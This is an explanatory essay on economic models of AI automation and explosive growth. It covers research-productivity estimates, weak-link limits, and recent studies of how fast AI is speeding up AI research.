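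Automation helps by concentrating the researchers. If a hundred people cover a hundred tasks and machines take over fifty, each remaining task has two people instead of one. There are also fewer human tasks to hold back the rest. The effect is the same as if the number of researchers were growing faster, by an extra rate c:

g = λ(n + c)/(1−φ)

Here c is the share of remaining tasks that machines take over each year, divided by 1−ε. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year and ε is 0.5, c is 2%. With λ at 1, φ at −1 and the number of researchers growing 2% a year, automation raises the growth of ideas from 1% to 2% a year. If the number of researchers stopped growing, automation alone would keep ideas growing at 1% a year.

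In this model, automating research raises the growth rate but doesn't make it keep rising, because ideas keep getting harder to find, which offsets the extra research effort. If automation stops partway, growth returns to its old rate. Trammell objects that the model takes the pace of automation as given, although automating research presumably requires research too. If the pace of automation depends on research, growth can become explosive for some values of the model's exponents.

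If ε is 1, even a single rise in the share of tasks that machines do has a permanent effect on growth. Suppose workers and researchers both increase at rate n, and that doubling all research inputs doubles the flow of ideas, so b + λ = 1. Capital grows as fast as output, at g + n. Repeating the earlier calculation gives

g = n/(β − b)

With β at 0.5 and n at 1%, ideas grow by 2% a year if machines do no research, 4% if they do a quarter of it and 10% if they do 40%. The formula no longer applies once machines do half the research. At exactly half, population growth causes a Type I explosion. Above half, the explosion is Type II and happens even without population growth.

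### Machines do all the research

In their second example, Aghion and colleagues let machines do every research task, while people still make the goods:

dA/dt = K·A^φ and Y = A·L

If capital simply kept pace with ideas, A could replace K in the first equation. The result would be dA/dt = A^(1+φ), which gives infinite output in finite time whenever φ is above zero. Capital actually lags behind, because it comes from past output, so the proof has to follow both quantities. Ignoring depreciation and setting the constants to 1, their growth rates are

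growth of A = K·A^φ/A

growth of K = A/K

The product of the growth rates of capital and ideas is A^φ. The two rates can't stay equal, because K/A would then be constant, so capital would grow at a constant rate while ideas accelerated. Ideas must therefore eventually grow faster than capital. The square of their growth rate is then larger than A^φ, so the growth rate itself is larger than A^(φ/2), which is enough for a Type II explosion.

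The lag between ideas and capital halves B from φ to φ/2. If φ is 0.5 and ideas are growing by 2% a year on the explosive path, output becomes infinite in 200 years. If φ is 0.1, it takes 1,000 years. If φ is zero, growth is constant, and if φ is negative, growth falls toward zero unless the population grows.

Aghion and colleagues also assume that doubling the machines doubles the flow of ideas. If machines duplicate each other's work, as people do, φ has to be above 1−λ instead of zero. In the notation that uses β, this condition is β < λ. Trammell and Korinek cite an economy-wide estimate that β is about three times λ. If so, fully automating research would raise the long-run growth rate of ideas only from a third to half of the population growth rate.

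The temporary effect could still be very large. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. This capacity had been doubling about every ten months. A burst of research on this scale could speed up the automation of goods production, which might then keep growth high.

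A model by the economists Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alex Oettl shows another way AI could change research. In the model, new ideas come from combining old ones, and a researcher who knows N ideas can form 2^N combinations. If useful discoveries rise only with the logarithm of the number of combinations, the model reduces to the standard research equation. If they rise with any positive power of that number, output becomes infinite in finite time. Trammell and Korinek infer that the power must be zero today, since growth is not exploding. AI could make it positive by finding the few useful combinations among the rest, as it already does with candidate drugs. But the explosion requires AI to keep doing this as the number of combinations grows exponentially, and its current uses in drug development are far from showing that it can.

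Faster research can also weaken the incentive to do it. In an appendix, Aghion and colleagues describe innovations that take two steps, the first done by machines and the second by people. An innovator earns profits only until the next innovation replaces theirs. When machines speed up the first step, these profits end sooner, so firms invest less in the second step. In the extreme case, the return on human research falls to zero and growth tapers off. This argument applies to research that firms do for profit, and a government could fund the second step instead.

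### Machines do part of both jobs

The third example is the most general. Machines do a share α of goods production and a share b of research, and the numbers of workers and researchers are constant:

dK/dt = s·L^(1−α)·A^ν·K^α − δK

dA/dt = K^b·S^λ·A^φ

As before, s is the saving rate and δ the depreciation rate. To see whether growth explodes, follow an improvement around the loop. If ideas improve by 1%, capital eventually rises by ν/(1−α)%, after allowing for the extra saving that the first gains make possible. If capital rises by 1%, the stock of ideas eventually rises by b/(1−φ)%. Multiplying the two effects gives the loop strength:

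γ = [ν/(1−α)]·[b/(1−φ)]

If γ is 0.8, a 1% improvement in ideas leads to a further 0.8%, then 0.64%, and the effect dies away. If γ is 1.2, the same improvement leads to a further 1.2%, then 1.44%, and the effect keeps getting larger. Growth therefore fades when γ is below 1, is constant when γ equals 1, and becomes a Type II explosion when γ is above 1.

If α, b and φ are all one half, then γ = 2ν, so the economy explodes if ν is above one half. If ν is 1, for example, a 1% improvement in ideas leads to 2% more capital, which leads to 2% more ideas. In that case, if output is growing by 2% a year on the explosive path and capital doesn't wear out, output becomes infinite in 350 years. If ν is 0.6 instead, it takes 1,150 years.

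The value of ν means little without φ, because ideas have no natural unit. Measuring the stock of ideas by A² instead of A would halve both ν and 1−φ, so γ would be the same. The simplest choice of units makes ν equal to 1. Growth then explodes if b/(1−α) is greater than β, the speed at which ideas get harder to find. The table applies this rule to different divisions of work between people and machines, assuming constant numbers of workers and researchers, ε = 1 and β > 0.

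| Who makes the goods | Only people do research | Machines do a share b of research | Machines do all research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people | Growth fades | Type II if b > β | Type II if β < 1 |
| Machines do a share α | Growth fades | Type II if b/(1−α) > β | Type II if 1/(1−α) > β |
| Only machines | Type I | Type II | Type II |

If β is 3 and machines do the same share of both jobs, that share has to be above 75%, the same threshold as in the earlier example of firms that learn from production. If machines do half of each job, γ is only one third.

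In the bottom row, β no longer matters once machines do any research. As α approaches 1, the first part of γ grows without bound, so no finite β can keep γ below 1. Trammell thought the chapter's headline result could have been that full automation of goods and research always leads to a Type II explosion, however quickly ideas get harder to find. The chapter did not quite state this.

In the middle of the table, where ε is 1, a fixed number of people does not put a ceiling on output, even though there would be no goods without workers and no new ideas without researchers. Suppose an economy has equal amounts of capital and labour, and each does half the tasks. If ε is 1, a hundred times as much capital raises output tenfold, and another hundredfold increase raises it tenfold again. If ε is 0.5, output can at most double, however much capital the economy adds.

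The result for partial automation depends on this assumption. When ε is below 1, Aghion and colleagues find that growth does not explode unless machines do every task. Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that weak links, meaning essential tasks whose productivity grows slowly, limit explosive growth.

### Proving the condition

The argument about loops is intuitive but doesn't prove that output becomes infinite at a finite date. A short proof, posted by Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, starts by replacing capital and ideas with powers of themselves:

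k = K^(1−α) and a = A^(1−φ)

This removes the diminishing returns from each equation. Capital appears on the right of its own equation as K^α. Multiplying both sides by (1−α)·K^(−α) cancels that term and turns the left side into the rate of change of k. The same method works for ideas. In the new variables the system is

dk/dt = c1·a^p − (1−α)·δ·k, where p = ν/(1−φ)

da/dt = c2·k^q, where q = b/(1−α)

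The constants c1 and c2 collect the saving rate and the numbers of workers and researchers. The product of the exponents, p·q, equals γ.

Now leave out depreciation and divide the first equation by the second. This gives k^q dk = (c1/c2)·a^p da, and adding up both sides gives

k^(q+1)/(q+1) = (c1/c2)·a^(p+1)/(p+1) + a constant

The posted proof reaches the same relation by a longer route, differentiating the second equation again. Once a is large, the constant hardly matters, so k is roughly proportional to a^((p+1)/(q+1)). Putting this into the equation for a leaves a single variable:

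da/dt ≈ c3·a^η, where η = q(p+1)/(q+1)

By the Osgood condition, a becomes infinite in finite time if η is greater than 1. That requires q(p+1) to be greater than q+1, which simplifies to p·q > 1. Since p·q is γ, this is the condition to be proved, γ > 1. Ideas, capital and output all become infinite on the same date.

Depreciation delays the explosion but doesn't change the condition for it. In the one-variable equation, an economy could be too small to outgrow its losses, but here even a poor economy eventually outgrows them. Its ideas don't wear out, and its capital never falls to zero because the return on capital is very high when there is little of it. Research therefore continues, slowly at first, until investment exceeds depreciation.

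### The error in the published proof

The 2019 chapter had the right condition but a faulty proof. Aghion and colleagues multiplied the two growth rates together, as they had in the second example, and concluded that the growth rate of ideas exceeds A^((γ−1)/2). The last step does not follow, and the inequality overstates how fast growth accelerates. For example, if α is close to zero, b is close to 1 and φ is 0.5, then γ is close to 2. The growth rate then rises at least as fast as the square root of A under the published inequality, but with roughly the fourth root in the exact solution.

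Philip Trammell found the error while reviewing the chapter for The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public evaluations of research. One author's website already had a copy with five corrections, and Trammell found five more mistakes, none of which overturned the main conclusions. Aghion and colleagues replied in February 2023 that they agreed with all the reviewers' points.

Trammell also supplied a correct proof, and Trammell and Korinek include a version in the appendix to their 2023 review. The proof tracks how the growth rates change. When γ is above 1, the growth rates of capital and ideas must both eventually rise, which limits how far either can fall behind the other. The growth rate of ideas therefore exceeds a multiple of some positive power of A, so output becomes infinite in finite time.

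Jones suspected there was a simpler proof and used the problem to test AI models. On 13 December 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro answered with the change of variables described above. Jones posted its proof on 2 January 2026 and wrote that he wished he had found it in 2017. His prompt had already defined γ and stated that the singularity occurs when γ is above 1, so the model contributed only the proof.

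### Machine intelligence that improves itself first

Futurists usually describe a different order of events, in which machines first make themselves far more intelligent and then transform the economy. Aghion and colleagues model this in their fourth example by dividing tasks into cognitive and physical ones. Let M be the productivity of machines at cognitive tasks. If machines improve themselves according to

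dM/dt = M^(1+B)

then M becomes infinite in finite time when B is above zero. This is an intelligence explosion, but whether output also becomes infinite depends on how intelligence affects the rest of the economy.

An intelligence explosion is not guaranteed, because each improvement may make the next one harder to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models AI research with a fixed number of people and amount of computing power. Better algorithms affect the search for further improvements directly, and they also produce more capable AI systems that help with the search. Progress accelerates on its own only if a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the flow of further improvements by more than 1%, counting both effects.

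Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one scale, to estimate roughly whether AI progress could sustain its own acceleration. They calculated that it would if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. For the period since the launch of coding agents, they estimated a gain of about 9% per point. This was still below the threshold in September 2026, but they also found evidence that it was rising.

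Many models of this process describe growth in the amount of machine labour rather than in intelligence. Ord explains that if AI systems do all the research, the labour they supply is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of their software, A. If computing power is held constant, the research equation becomes dA/dt ∝ A^(1+λ−β), and A becomes infinite in finite time if λ is greater than β. Ord considers this a lower bound on what might happen, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent.

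Models that treat more labour as equivalent to better labour can also exaggerate progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that in these models, enough first-year computer science students could outperform Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper treats this as implausible, so it separates efficiency from capability, which is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all. Making AI cheaper to run does not help with tasks it can't do.

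If intelligence became infinite, output would too, provided the elasticity of substitution between cognitive and physical tasks is 1 or more. But Aghion and colleagues think it uncontroversial that physical tasks are essential, in which case the direct effect on output could be modest. For example, an unlimited supply of architects could not build a house without bricks and someone or something to lay them. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI might improve rapidly at AI research without improving as much at other economically valuable work, so some cognitive tasks could also hold back output.

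Intelligence could still affect output indirectly, by finding better ways to do physical work. If P is productivity at physical tasks, Aghion and colleagues write

dP/dt = M^c·F(K, L)

Here c measures how much intelligence speeds up innovation in physical work, and F(K, L) is the contribution of capital and labour to that innovation. With K and L fixed, P explodes along with M only if c is at least as large as B, so they are not quite right to say that it must do so whenever c is positive. When B is large, most of the rise in intelligence comes just before it becomes infinite, which leaves little time to use it. Suppose B is 1, c is 0.5, and M and F both start at 1. Intelligence becomes infinite after one unit of time, but physical productivity rises by only two units in that time.

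Even a large c would not be enough if physical laws put a ceiling on P, a possibility Aghion and colleagues allow for in a footnote. With such a ceiling, output would be finite on every date as long as physical tasks are essential, even with infinitely intelligent machines.

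## How quickly research runs into diminishing returns

Whether partial automation can make output infinite depends heavily on β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. In an economy with a constant population, where machines do half the work of producing goods and half the research, output becomes infinite in finite time if β is 0.9, but growth fades if β is 1.1. Economists estimate β by comparing the growth of research effort with the growth of productivity.

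### Measuring β

When people do all the research and λ is 1, the research equation makes the growth rate of ideas equal to S/A^β. Dividing by the number of researchers leaves 1/A^β, which economists call research productivity. It falls by about β% each time the stock of ideas rises by 1%, so

β = (yearly fall in research productivity)/(yearly growth of ideas)

Suppose the number of researchers grows by 4% a year and ideas grow at a steady 2% a year. Each researcher contributes about 4% less to growth every year, and β is 4/2 = 2. If λ is below 1, the same calculation gives β/λ instead of β. In the data, duplicated work among researchers looks the same as ideas becoming harder to find.

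The best-known estimates come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. For the US economy, they measured ideas by total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of capital and labour do not explain. This corresponds to A in the goods equation when ν is 1. They measured research effort by dividing spending on research and other intellectual property by the wages of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired.

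By this measure, US research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3% a year, while the growth rate of productivity has nearly halved. Research productivity has therefore fallen by a factor of 41, or 5.1% a year. Productivity grew by about 1.65% a year on average, and dividing 5.1 by 1.65 gives a β of 3.1. At that β, research effort has to double about every 14 years to keep productivity growing at the same rate.

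An economy-wide figure could hide a shift of effort towards harder subjects, so Bloom and colleagues made the same comparison for particular industries and products.

| What improved | Research counted | Yearly fall in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| US productivity | All US research | 5.1% | 3.1 |
| US farm productivity | US farm research | 3.7% | 2.2 |
| US farm productivity | Farm research worldwide | 5.5% | 3.3 |
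| US corn yields | Seed research only | 9.9% | 7.2 |
| US corn yields | Seed research and crop protection | 6.2% | 4.5 |
| Productivity of chip makers | Chip research | 5.6% | 0.4 |
| Transistors per chip | Chip research | 6.8% | 0.2 |

Chips are the paper's most famous example of falling research productivity. Keeping chip density doubling on schedule now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Yet chips also have the lowest β in the table. Density grew by about 35% a year over the same period, so each 1% improvement made the next one only 0.2% harder.

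### How reliable the estimates are

Estimates of β for corn and farming depend heavily on what counts as research. Adding crop protection to seed research lowers β for corn from 7.2 to 4.5, and counting foreign research raises β for farming from 2.2 to 3.3. The economy-wide estimate has the same problem. Much invention in the 1930s happened in workshops without research budgets, so the data may overstate how fast research has grown. If research effort actually grew by 3.3% a year instead of 4.3%, β would be about 2.5.

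The measure of output is just as uncertain. When a new product costs more than the one it replaces, statisticians have to decide how much of the difference reflects better quality and how much is inflation. If they miss improvements in quality, they understate productivity growth and economists overstate β. If true growth were one percentage point higher every year, β would fall from 3.1 to below 2. The estimate of β could also be too low, because education and better management raise productivity too. If research accounted for only half of productivity growth, β would be about 6.

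Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a commentary on the paper, questions the benchmark used by Bloom and colleagues. They say that ideas are getting harder to find whenever a constant number of researchers produces a falling percentage growth rate. One could instead expect a constant number of researchers to add the same absolute amount to productivity each year, as the research equation implies when β is 1. By this looser standard, improving chips has become easier, but improving the economy as a whole has still become harder.

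### What β of 3.1 implies for automation

Falling research productivity does not rule out accelerating growth because, as Roodman points out, increasing returns to all inputs together can outweigh it. Whether they do depends on the loop strength, γ. With research fully automated and ν set to 1,

γ = 1/[(1−α)·3.1]

γ is above 1 only if α is above about 68%. At today's α of roughly a third, γ is 0.48. If this is right, automating every laboratory would not cause an explosion until machines' share of the work of producing goods also roughly doubled.

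The threshold is no more certain than β. It falls to 44% if β is 1.8 and rises to 83% if β is 6.

### Research sectors that help one another

The calculation treats all ideas as one stock with a single β. It leaves out an important effect of research on chips and software, which makes artificial researchers cheaper. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models software, hardware and general technology as separate research sectors, each with its own β.

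In their model, the amount of work that AI can do depends on how much the economy spends on computing, how much computing a dollar buys and how efficiently software uses it. Multiplying the three gives the size of the AI workforce. Let f be the share of formerly human tasks that AI does, with a subscript for each sector: Y for goods, S for software research, H for hardware research and A for all other research. If the AI workforce grows by 1%, then in the long run

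- goods output rises by f_Y%, once the economy has built the extra capital that the first gains pay for;
- software becomes f_S/β_S% more efficient;
- a dollar buys f_H/β_H% more computing;
- general technology improves by f_A/β_A%, which raises output by f_A/[(1−α)·β_A]%.

Higher output pays for more computing, and better hardware and software allow each dollar to support more AI workers. All four effects therefore enlarge the AI workforce again, and their sizes add up. Growth becomes a Type II explosion if

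f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/[(1−α)·β_A] > 1

Davidson and colleagues use a β of about 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for general technology. With α at a third, f_Y and f_S each have a weight of 1 in the sum, f_H has a weight of 5 and f_A has a weight of about 0.5. If AI does the same share of tasks everywhere, the sum is about 7.5 times that share, so it passes 1 when AI does 13% of tasks. The threshold is 17% if AI works only on software and hardware research, and 20% if it works only on hardware research.

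These thresholds are far below 68% because improvements in chips and software let a dollar of saving buy more AI workers every year, while in the simpler model it always buys the same quantity of machines. The authors' column in World Commerce Review says that automating a task in hardware research matters about ten times as much as automating one in goods production. By the condition above, it matters five times as much, and the tenfold ratio fits the comparison between hardware research and general research.

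Growth would speed up well before the threshold. If the four terms add up to 0.5, feedback doubles the effect of any gain in the AI workforce, and at 0.9 it multiplies the effect by ten. According to the column, automating 8% of tasks in the full model is enough to double the economy's steady growth rate. The growth rate would rise to that new level and stay there. Just above the threshold, output could take many decades to become infinite.

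The economy is further from the 13% threshold than it may seem, because the model counts a task as automated only when AI can do it in place of a person. A programmer's task is not automated if the programmer uses AI but still has to direct and check its work. The model also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, which keeps the remaining human tasks from holding back output.

### How far the result rests on chips and software

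Hardware accounts for two thirds of the sum of 7.5, so the thresholds depend mostly on β. The table shows the thresholds for other values of β, with everything else unchanged.

| β for software | β for hardware | Threshold, all sectors | Threshold, software and hardware research | Threshold, hardware research only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 13% | 17% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 14% | 18% | 20% |
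| 1 | 0.4 | 20% | 29% | 40% |
| 1 | 1 | 29% | 50% | No explosion |
| 2 | 1 | 34% | 67% | No explosion |

Doubling β for hardware from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the first threshold from 13% to 20%, while doubling β for software hardly changes it. Bloom and colleagues found a hardware β of 0.4 when they measured chip makers' productivity instead of chip density, so the higher value is not an extreme assumption. The model depends on how much useful computing a dollar buys, and chip density is only a rough guide to that. The 0.2 estimate also comes from four decades in which engineers could keep shrinking transistors, so it is weak evidence of how hard progress will be once they no longer can.

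The model's most striking result depends on software instead. In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues fitted to recent trends in AI, full automation of software research and 5% automation everywhere else lead to a singularity within six years. With the estimates above, software contributes 1 to the sum and the other sectors add 0.32, so the total stays above 1 even if β for hardware is 1. But if β for software is above about 1.5, the total falls below 1 and there is no explosion.

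Economists know less about β for software than for the whole economy. Davidson and colleagues draw on work by Anson Ho and co-authors, who found that the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012, so efficiency has roughly tripled each year. Calculating β also requires the growth rate of research effort, which depends heavily on how effort is measured. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to the column. If research effort grew at that pace, β would be about 1.1. If effort meant the number of researchers, and that number rose by half each year, β would be less than 0.4.

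The choice matters because AI can take over researchers' work without supplying the computing power for experiments. If most past progress came from larger experiments, automating the researchers would speed up software progress by less than the low β suggests. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress could not yet sustain its own acceleration in September 2026.

### Does research really run into diminishing returns?

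All these estimates follow semi-endogenous growth theory in attributing falling research productivity to ideas getting harder to find, but there are other explanations. Elias Dinopoulos and Constantinos Syropoulos proposed in 2007 that much of the added effort goes into protecting existing profits. The entrepreneur Patrick Collison has suggested that red tape and changes in culture have made researchers less productive. If either is right, estimates of β partly reflect institutions, which can change.

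Trammell's *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* describes the main rival in growth theory, a family of "second-wave" models in which a constant research effort can improve a given product at a constant percentage rate forever. When the population grows, firms develop more products and spread the additional researchers across them. Suppose 1,000 researchers work on 100 products, with ten on each. If both numbers double, there are still ten researchers per product, and each product improves as fast as before. Growth per researcher has halved across the economy, although no product has become harder to improve.

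Bloom and colleagues' studies of chips and crops seemed to answer this, because research effort rose steeply even on single products. Philippe Aghion and co-authors replied in 2025 that firms may abandon a product when it becomes hard to improve and switch to one with more room for progress. A study of candles would then find sharply falling returns, while people who might once have improved candles were making rapid progress on electric lamps. Trammell accepts this reply and concludes that the product studies do not settle the dispute.

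He also found a serious problem in the second-wave models. If 1,000 researchers working on 100 products produce steady growth, moving them all to 50 products should make each of those improve faster, and moving them to 25 should speed up progress again. In the standard models, a large enough quantity of the remaining products can make up for the lost variety. An economy that kept narrowing its range, faster and faster, could therefore produce infinite output in an arbitrarily short time, without any automation. Any government or large firm could have tried a mild version of this, and it is hard to believe that all of them missed the opportunity.

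Alwyn Young's 1998 model, the earliest of these, is the exception. In it, ideas do not get harder to find, but putting more researchers on the same product at the same time achieves very little. Trammell considers an extreme version, in which no number of researchers can improve a product faster than some maximum rate. He finds this plausible because perhaps no team, however large or brilliant, could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes.

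If extra research effort cannot speed up discovery, full automation leads at most to a Type I explosion, as in the fully automated economy whose machines improve at a steady rate. A low β, even zero, therefore does not guarantee a Type II explosion, in which output becomes infinite on a definite date.

The alternative is that economies have wasted most of their research on unnecessary variety. In that case, automated researchers could bring about hyperbolic growth by coordinating their work, even if they were no smarter or more numerous than human researchers were generations ago. Trammell finds this much less plausible.

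Trammell's best guess is that ideas getting harder to find explains most, but not all, of the long decline in research productivity. He worries that studies of AI and growth, including his own with Korinek, have used the semi-endogenous model almost exclusively. Most second-wave models have a weakness of their own, since they require β for each product to be exactly zero, much as the models Solow criticised required exactly constant returns to capital. Trammell points to models by Pietro Peretto that avoid this requirement but worsen the problem of excess variety.

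### How much AI already speeds up AI research

Researchers can now study automated research more directly by examining AI developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside investigation so far. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, computing budgets, staffing and employee surveys at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It also interviewed about 15 employees.

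METR estimated that Anthropic's models have improved on well-defined tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

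Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Public data alone are weaker evidence of acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump in capability with no lasting change of pace. The acceleration is clear once the data include models that Anthropic uses internally.

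Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling the work of researchers, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. AI improves both because developers use more computing power and because they find better methods. If better methods normally account for half of progress, and computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If they account for two thirds, they have to improve two and a half times as fast.

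Finding better methods takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power grows no faster than before, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times as much research labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the earlier steps, Cotra estimates that it takes four to nine times as much. The requirement rises over time because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. Her rough figure for late 2026 is ten times, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report informally.

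The research equation implies that research effort must grow twice as fast to sustain the doubled pace. Cotra writes in a subtitle that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. Compounding would require AI's contribution to research to grow even faster. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, though Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. One doubling over about a year is compatible with a step increase in the pace of AI progress or with either type of explosion.

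### From faster AI progress to faster output growth

METR measured progress with an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and a point on that index does not correspond to a fixed amount of goods and services. A higher-scoring model raises output only when people use it for work that earlier models could not do, or when it does the same work more cheaply. Much of METR's evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, and Lorica cautions that this evidence may not apply to more complex work.

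In Davidson and colleagues' model, the effect of a larger AI workforce on output depends on how much of the economy's work AI does. If AI does 1% of the goods-production tasks that people used to do, doubling the AI workforce raises output by only about 0.7% in the long run. If developers reach next year's model six months early, the economy gets that gain six months sooner. For AI progress to speed up growth substantially, AI has to take over more tasks outside the companies that build it, and firms have to reorganise their work and buy enough computing power to run it.

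Research in other fields may not speed up as much as AI research has. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) models how AI affects discovery in different areas, from software design to cancer treatment. He finds that the gain depends on the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them and how much the remaining tasks limit progress. Software experiments can run entirely on a computer, but cancer drugs still have to be tested in patients, and measuring a five-year survival rate takes five years however good the models are.

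## Essential tasks that still need people

The low thresholds for an explosion with partial automation assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks, ε, is 1. If ε is below 1, the tasks that people still do become weak links, which limit output no matter how well machines do the rest. Weak links can prevent an explosion or only delay it, depending mainly on how fast machines take over those tasks.

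### Why cheap tasks matter less and less

Suppose an economy has two equally important tasks. Machines do the first, people do the second, and ε is 0.5. If X1 and X2 are the quantities of the two tasks, output is

Y = 2/(1/X1 + 1/X2)

Both quantities start at 1, so output also starts at 1. If machines do ten times as much of their task, output rises to 1.82. If they do a hundred times as much, it rises to 1.98, and no further increase can take it to 2.

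Meanwhile, the machines' task gets so cheap that people spend less on it in total. A tenfold increase in its quantity cuts its price to a hundredth of the human task's price and its share of all spending from 50% to 9%. A hundredfold increase cuts that share to 1%. The economist William Baumol described this pattern, now known as Baumol's cost disease, in 1967. Farming and manufacturing became much more productive and shrank as a share of the economy, while services with slower productivity growth took up more of it. Aghion and colleagues suggest that automation drives this shift.

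The shift in spending also slows growth, because output growth is the average of each task's growth, weighted by spending. Suppose the machines' task grows by 10% a year and the human task by 0.5%. Output grows by 5.25% at first, but by only 1.3% after 25 years and 0.6% after 50. The machines' task is still growing by 10% a year, but it accounts for very little of the spending.

Similarly, computers' share of income in US private business has fallen from a peak of about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, according to Jones and Tonetti, even though computing power has grown enormously. In his essay on AI and the economic future, Jones notes that a desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.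 This example describes ordinary software better than current AI agents, which can make some of these decisions themselves.

As automation makes some tasks cheap, more income goes to the tasks that are still scarce, so partial automation can raise wages. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Jones attributes this to the other work they do besides reading scans. He expects wages to fall in jobs where AI can do every task, such as driving for Uber.

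### What infinite productivity would be worth

How much would output rise if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks? Let X1 be the quantity of those tasks and X0 the quantity of everything else. With ε below 1, output follows

Y^(−k) = a0·X0^(−k) + a1·X1^(−k), where k = (1−ε)/ε

The constants a0 and a1 measure how important the two groups are. In a competitive market, each term's share of the total equals that group's share of spending. Let s be the share that goes to the tasks in X1 before the change, so that the other term is (1−s)·Y^(−k). When X1 becomes infinite, its own term falls to zero and only the other one remains:

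Ynew^(−k) = (1−s)·Y^(−k)

Solving for the gain gives

Ynew/Y = (1/(1−s))^(ε/(1−ε))

The table gives the new level of output as a multiple of the old one.

| Share of spending on the tasks | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Software accounts for about 2% of US output. Infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2% if ε is 0.5, and by less than 1% if ε is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also consider all cognitive work that someone could do remotely on a computer. They take this to be half of all labour, or about a third of the economy. Infinite productivity in this work would raise output by 50% if ε is 0.5, and by 19% (they report 18%) if ε is 0.3. As ε approaches 1, the gain grows without limit, even for a task with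 a tiny share of spending.

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), written by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, reports a similar calculation from it. In that calculation, cognitive labour makes up half of all inputs and replacing it raises output by 19%, which matches the formula when ε is 0.2. Jones adds that weak links may bring the risks of AI forward while delaying the benefits. An attacker who uses AI to hack the financial system has to break only one link, whereas output rises substantially only when most links get stronger.

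These gains are too small in one respect, because the formula keeps everyone in the same job. If machines did all cognitive work, the people who used to do it could move to the remaining human tasks. If they all moved and were as good at those tasks as the people already doing them, labour in those tasks would double. With the same capital stock, output would then rise by 48% instead of 19% if ε is 0.3, and it would double if ε is 0.5. That is the most that moving people could add, since some of them would be worse at the new tasks. The extra output would also pay for more capital, which would raise output further.

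The formula also leaves out research. Besides making ordinary production cheaper, better software helps researchers find new ideas and design better chips, so an economy with infinitely productive software would gain more than 2% over time. How much more depends on the weak links in research and on how fast ideas get harder to find.

### Constant growth with almost everything automated

So far the set of automated tasks has been fixed. If it keeps growing, output can rise without limit, because there are fewer and fewer weak links. Let α again be the share of tasks that machines do. With ε below 1, this is no longer the same as capital's share of income. If machines are so plentiful that only labour limits output, then

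Y = L·(1/(1−α))^(1/(1−ε))

This formula resembles the one for infinite productivity, but its exponent is larger because people move to the remaining tasks. If machines do half the tasks and ε is 0.5, output is four times as high as with no automation. It doubles because half the tasks no longer limit output, and doubles again because each remaining task has twice as many workers.

Suppose machines take over a constant share m of the remaining human tasks every year. Output then grows at the rate

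m/(1−ε)

With m at 1% and ε at 0.5, the economy grows by a steady 2% a year, while the share of tasks that people do falls to 37% after 100 years and below 1% after 500. Aghion and colleagues simulated an economy of this kind and found that capital's share of income levelled off at about a third. Workers kept the rest even as their share of the tasks shrank towards zero, because the few remaining human tasks were essential and expensive.

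This could help explain why growth has been steady during two centuries of automation. In the simulation, however, automation is the only form of progress, and machines never get better at tasks they have already taken over. In a second simulation, Aghion and colleagues let general technology improve by 2% a year and set the pace of automation to keep capital's share of income constant. Growth then accelerated, even though capital's share did not change.

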